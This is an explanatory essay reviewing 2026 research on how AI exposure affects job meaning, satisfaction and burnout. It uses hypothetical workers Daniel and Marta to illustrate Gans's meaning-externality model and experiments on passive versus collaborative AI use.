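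A gap of 0.1 points is small, and most of the ratings came from a language model, GPT-4o. Its answers differed from the workers' by 1.1 points on average, though workers differed from one another by about 1.0. Averaging over thousands of tasks removes random errors, but it wouldn't remove a consistent bias, such as a tendency to assume that people enjoy creative work. When Ranjit and colleagues used only the workers' own ratings, six of the seven results held up, including those for happiness and freedom, but the result for creativity did not.

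Patents are also an imperfect guide because they show what inventors are working on, not what employers have bought. And the comparison covers only computer work, so we can't use it to judge whether AI will reach Daniel's job before Marta's.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares whole occupations instead, combining workers' ratings of satisfaction and meaning with two well-known estimates of which jobs machines could affect. By the 2013 estimates, the jobs most at risk were those that people found less satisfying and meaningful. By the 2023 estimates, which account for language models, that relationship had disappeared. Good jobs therefore no longer seem safer from AI, though this doesn't show that they are more exposed than bad ones.

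The paper names teachers and therapists among those under threat, but Ranjit and colleagues found that AI was less likely to affect the personal side of such jobs. Both could be right, because the 2023 estimates count a task as exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes. Writing a therapist's notes might qualify even if the therapy itself doesn't.

AI also affects plenty of dull work. Ranjit and colleagues found that tasks exposed to AI in office support, production and farming scored much lower for creativity, positive feelings and freedom than exposed tasks in the arts or science. A data-entry clerk and an illustrator could both lose their work to AI, though one may have enjoyed it far more than the other.

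### What workers want to hand over

The best reason for optimism is that workers would often be glad to hand some tasks over to AI. Ranjit and colleagues cite studies in which workers accepted AI for repetitive digital work but wanted to keep tasks that involve judgment, coordination and dealing with people. AI is also less likely to take over tasks that depend on relationships, so the work people lose could, to some extent, be the work they want to give up.

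The match is far from perfect, since Daniel's translating is both digital and the part of his job he likes best. A standard job description wouldn't show that he likes it. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (2026) criticises earlier studies of exposure for relying on such descriptions and overlooking how workers experience their tasks. It proposes asking workers how pointless each task feels and whether they want AI to do it.

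Workers also don't usually decide what to automate, and developers don't always share their preferences. Ranjit and colleagues asked 197 developers what kind of AI system they would design for these tasks. The developers favoured polite, strict and imaginative systems, while workers wanted straightforward, tolerant and practical ones.

An employer may even have a reason to automate the tasks people enjoy. Gans (2026), in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, considers hourly contracts that set a minimum time for a task but no maximum. A shop assistant who loves arranging displays might spend longer on them than the shop wants, and automating the displays would prevent that. Gans finds that this motive disappears when a salaried contract can set pay for the whole mix of tasks, so it may matter more for hourly workers than for someone like Daniel.

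### How a job can lose meaning before AI replaces anyone

Gans has also shown how AI could make a job less meaningful while the worker keeps doing exactly the same thing. The model in *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026), a working paper from July, starts from two things that workers value besides pay. They like producing something useful, and they like knowing that their own performance makes a difference. A machine that could do the task doesn't affect the usefulness of the work, but it reduces the difference the worker makes:

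difference the worker makes = value of the work − value of what would exist without that worker

Suppose one of Daniel's translations is worth 10 to a client who would otherwise probably get a poor one worth 4. Daniel's work then makes a difference of 6. If he watches an AI system produce a translation worth 9, the difference falls to 1, even if his firm never buys the system. SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026), a blog post explaining an earlier version of the paper, says that the loss depends on the worker knowing about the machine and believing it works.

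Pay determines who bears the loss. Suppose Daniel could earn $60,000 in a job that means nothing to him, but will translate for $50,000 because he values the meaning he gets from translating at $10,000. He values doing something useful at $4,000 and making a difference at $6,000. An AI system that could do the same work would cost $54,000 to run, so the firm has no reason to switch.

Then the developer demonstrates the system in public, and the $6,000 falls to $1,000. Daniel now wants $55,000 to stay. The developer can offer the system for slightly less than that and still make a profit. The system can now replace Daniel because his job has become less attractive, even though the system itself hasn't improved. The developer gains up to $1,000 a year and the firm's costs rise by almost $5,000, so society is about $4,000 worse off.

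If an older contract already paid Daniel $53,000, he would have started out $3,000 better off than in his next-best job, a difference economists call his rent. He would bear the first $3,000 of any loss before he had a reason to leave. If there were few other jobs, his rent would be much larger, because almost any job would be better than the alternative. His employer would then have little reason to compensate him, and he would bear most of the loss.

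An earlier summary of Gans's paper calls this a "meaning externality", because a developer can profit from a demonstration without compensating other people for the meaning they lose. It also distinguishes between improving a machine, which produces better work, and publicising it, which only makes human work seem less valuable. The current version adds that developers may give extra weight to tasks whose meaning a machine would remove, which could lead them to automate a meaningful but lower-paid task before a better-paid one. This is a theoretical reason to expect AI to take good work, but Gans hasn't shown that developers choose their projects this way.

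The model depends on people caring whether anyone else could do their work. Most workers already know that somebody could, and nurses don't usually find their job pointless just because the hospital has other nurses. People might mind being replaceable by a machine more than by a colleague, but the model doesn't establish that. As SmarterArticles points out, the model also counts all the meaning people feel as a benefit, even if they feel it only because they don't know what machines can do. Someone who would rather know the truth might not count that as a benefit.

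If Gans is right, the harm would be unequal. Marta is already easy to replace, so a machine would hardly change how much difference she makes. Daniel isn't easy to replace, so he has much more of this kind of meaning to lose.

### Experiments on meaning and AI

Nikolova and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to testing Gans's idea. They asked 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people to judge three slogans for a campaign to encourage drinking more water. Everyone saw the same slogans, but some read that a human professional had written them and others that an AI system had. Participants rated how meaningful the task was and could then suggest their own slogan.

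People who thought the slogans came from AI found the task less meaningful by about 0.07 standard deviations, a small effect. They were also 3.4 percentage points (about 13%) less likely to suggest a slogan, though Dutch participants accounted for most of this difference. Because the labels were assigned at random, they must have caused these differences.

The result doesn't fit Gans's mechanism very well. Participants thought the AI slogans were worse, even though the slogans were identical, and had less faith in the AI system's ability to write a good one. By Gans's reasoning, a weaker alternative should have made their own contribution seem more valuable. Perhaps people find it less meaningful to work on something a machine made. A closer test would show people a machine doing their own job well and then measure how they felt about continuing.

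Another experiment, published in *Scientific Reports*, tested what happens when people use AI themselves. According to Penn State, where some of the researchers work, the participants were professionals in human resources, communications and management. The paper's abstract, which appears in beSpacific's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness*, reports 269 people in the experiment and 270 in a follow-up survey. They did writing tasks like those in their jobs, under one of three conditions:

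- They wrote without AI.
- They copied text that AI had produced, which the researchers call passive use.
- They wrote a draft and then used AI to improve it, which the researchers call collaborative use.

Passive use of AI lowered people's sense that the work was theirs by nearly 20% and their sense that it was meaningful by about 10%. It also lowered their confidence that they could do the work without AI. Their confidence and sense of meaning stayed lower when they went back to writing on their own. Collaborative use produced about the same results as working without AI.

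But people who copied also enjoyed the task more and were happier with the result, HR Dive reports. Copying took away some toil and some meaning, which shows on a small scale how affective wellbeing (how good people feel) differs from eudaimonic wellbeing (how meaningful they find what they do).

The experiment is good evidence that how people use AI affects how they feel about a task, but it can't show how they would feel after a year. Nobody's career depended on the writing, and people who copy text because a researcher told them to may feel less responsible for it than people who chose to. Many employers may also not give people time to write a draft first. If Daniel's firm buys an AI system and then expects twice as many contracts a day, he may have to work passively even if he would rather not.

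A conference poster suggests that people with bad jobs could lose more meaning when they use AI. In *Beyond Performance*, Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues (2026) had 408 people do a task with or without AI. Using AI reduced their sense of meaning and ownership, but less so among people who were very satisfied with their jobs. This is the reverse of what the Gans model implies for Marta and Daniel. Perhaps satisfied workers lose less because their jobs give them other sources of meaning.

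### Fear of losing the job

In November 2026, *Frontiers in Public Health* published a survey of 337 information and communication technology workers in China. According to Kommersant's *Трудоголизм связали с угрозой автоматизации* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, participants first said how much they worried about technology replacing employees, how meaningful they found their work and how prone they were to overwork. A month later, they answered questions about burnout.

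People who worried more about being replaced also tended to overwork more, especially if they found their jobs meaningful. Those who overworked showed more signs of burnout a month later. Daniel, for example, might stay late to prove he is worth keeping and end up exhausted by a job he used to love.

The survey can't show that fear caused the burnout. The researchers measured burnout only once, so some people may have been burnt out before the survey began. An anxious person might also worry about AI, work too much and feel exhausted without any of these causing the others. The results may not apply to a country or industry where people have less reason to work long hours.

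Gallup found a similar pattern in the United States. Workers who were more anxious about losing their jobs to AI were less satisfied with their work, more burned out, and more likely to want to leave, though workers who already dislike their jobs may be quicker to believe that those jobs will disappear. People who used AI also tended to become more anxious, except where managers followed well-structured practices.

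Studies have found mixed results on how using AI affects workers' well-being. *Workplace AI Usage, Intrinsic Motivation, and Job Burnout* found that workers who used AI more had slightly more burnout later. A loss of interest in the work for its own sake seemed to explain part of the link. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being*, AI use predicted better feelings at work among 360 employees in knowledge-intensive industries. The WorkAI project's *New WorkAI study* reports on a Finnish survey that began with 2,109 workers in autumn 2024 and followed them for a year. Frequent AI use alone didn't seem to make them more exhausted.

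The review *Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout* points out that most research in this area is observational, so people who use AI a lot may differ from other workers in many ways. Nikolova and colleagues also cite larger studies that found little or no relation between AI and job satisfaction. These results suggest that AI hasn't yet made the average worker much happier or unhappier. An average effect close to zero could still include people who have lost their favourite task and people who have lost their least favourite.

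### Who could be hit twice

People who love work that AI can do may find their jobs less meaningful while they still have them, and would lose more than most if those jobs disappeared. Art directors, programmers and translators like Daniel are in this position. They may have savings and qualifications to fall back on, but these would not replace the work they love.

AI could also harm people with poor jobs and few savings twice, first by making their jobs worse and then by ending them. SmarterArticles describes research by Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev on 20 European countries, which found that robots reduced workers' sense of meaning and autonomy. Between 2005 and 2020, the use of robots rose by 389% on average, and this went with a 3.5% fall in meaningfulness for the average worker. A machine that takes over part of a dull job may therefore leave the worker with even duller tasks, possibly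 for years. If the job then ends, a call-centre worker might be relieved never to take another angry call, but the relief wouldn't last long without money for the rent.

These groups overlap. A freelance illustrator may love drawing but earn very little from it, with no employer to provide redundancy pay and no union to negotiate for them. If AI took that work, the illustrator would lose as much meaning as Daniel and have as little to live on as the call-centre worker.
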